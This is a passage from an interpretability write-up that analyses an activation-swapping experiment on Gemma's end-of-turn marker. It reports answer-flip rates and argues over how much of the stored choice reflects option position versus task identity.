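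Either possibility could make the preference probe transfer poorly to a new format. If the probe reads only one of ten signals behind a choice, it predicts well only while that signal stays correlated with the other nine, and a new format could break the correlation. If part of the probe's score comes from features that don't affect the model's choices, a new format could change the score without changing the choices.

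### Swapping the stored choice

In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues replaced all of Gemma's activations at one token, not just the part along the probe's direction. The token was the end-of-turn marker, where the main probe also reads. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Show Gemma two tasks and record whether it answers "Task A" or "Task B".
2. Show the same tasks in the opposite order and copy the activations at the end-of-turn marker.
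3. Run the first prompt again, with the copied activations in place of the original ones.
4. Check whether the answer flips.

The answer flipped in 56.9% of the 9,611 prompts that could be scored. A follow-up test on 200 prompts varied the prompt that received the copy. When it had the same two tasks, about 84% of the answers flipped. When its options were renamed "Task 1" and "Task 2", about 75% still flipped, so the marker doesn't just store the letter of the answer. When it had two unrelated tasks, about 31% flipped.

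Gilg and colleagues infer that the marker stores both a position, such as "choose the second task", and the identity of the preferred task. On this reading, the position accounts for the 31% because it still works when the tasks are new, and the identity accounts for the remaining 53 percentage points because it has an effect only if that task is one of the options. Position would then make up a little over a third of the effect (31/84).

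That division probably attributes too many of the flips to the task's identity. Suppose Gemma always prefers a poem to a proof, so it answers "Task A" when the poem comes first and "Task B" when the proof comes first. If the copy from the second prompt makes it answer "Task B" in the first, it has now chosen the proof. A stored preference for the poem would have kept the answer at "Task A", so for a pair like this, a flip is evidence of a stored position. Identity can explain a flip only when Gemma's choice of task depends on the order, for example because it always picks whichever comes first. Separate flip rates for these two kinds of pair would give a much clearer division.

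The 31% may also understate the role of position. If the unrelated tasks were chosen without regard to Gemma's preferences, Gemma would already favour the copied position in about half the prompts. The copy couldn't flip those answers, so even a perfect position signal would flip only about 50% of answers. The drop from 84% to 31% shows that the copy works better when the original tasks are present, but not that the extra 53 points come from a stored preference.

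Swapping a single layer's activations at the end-of-turn marker flipped more than half of the answers between layers 28 and 34, but had almost no effect up to layer 24 or from layer 35 on. This suggests that Gemma first evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, where steering works, and then gathers information about the choice at the end-of-turn marker. Probes can still read preferences from the marker well after layer 35, even though changing it there no longer affects the answer.

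The swap replaces every activation at the marker, so it doesn't show that the probe's direction carries the choice. Swapping only the part along that direction would test this. The probe was trained on prompts with a single task, where there is no position to choose, so its direction can capture at most the part of the stored choice that concerns the task. A rating prompt has no first or second option either, so a stored position could not help a model produce a rating.
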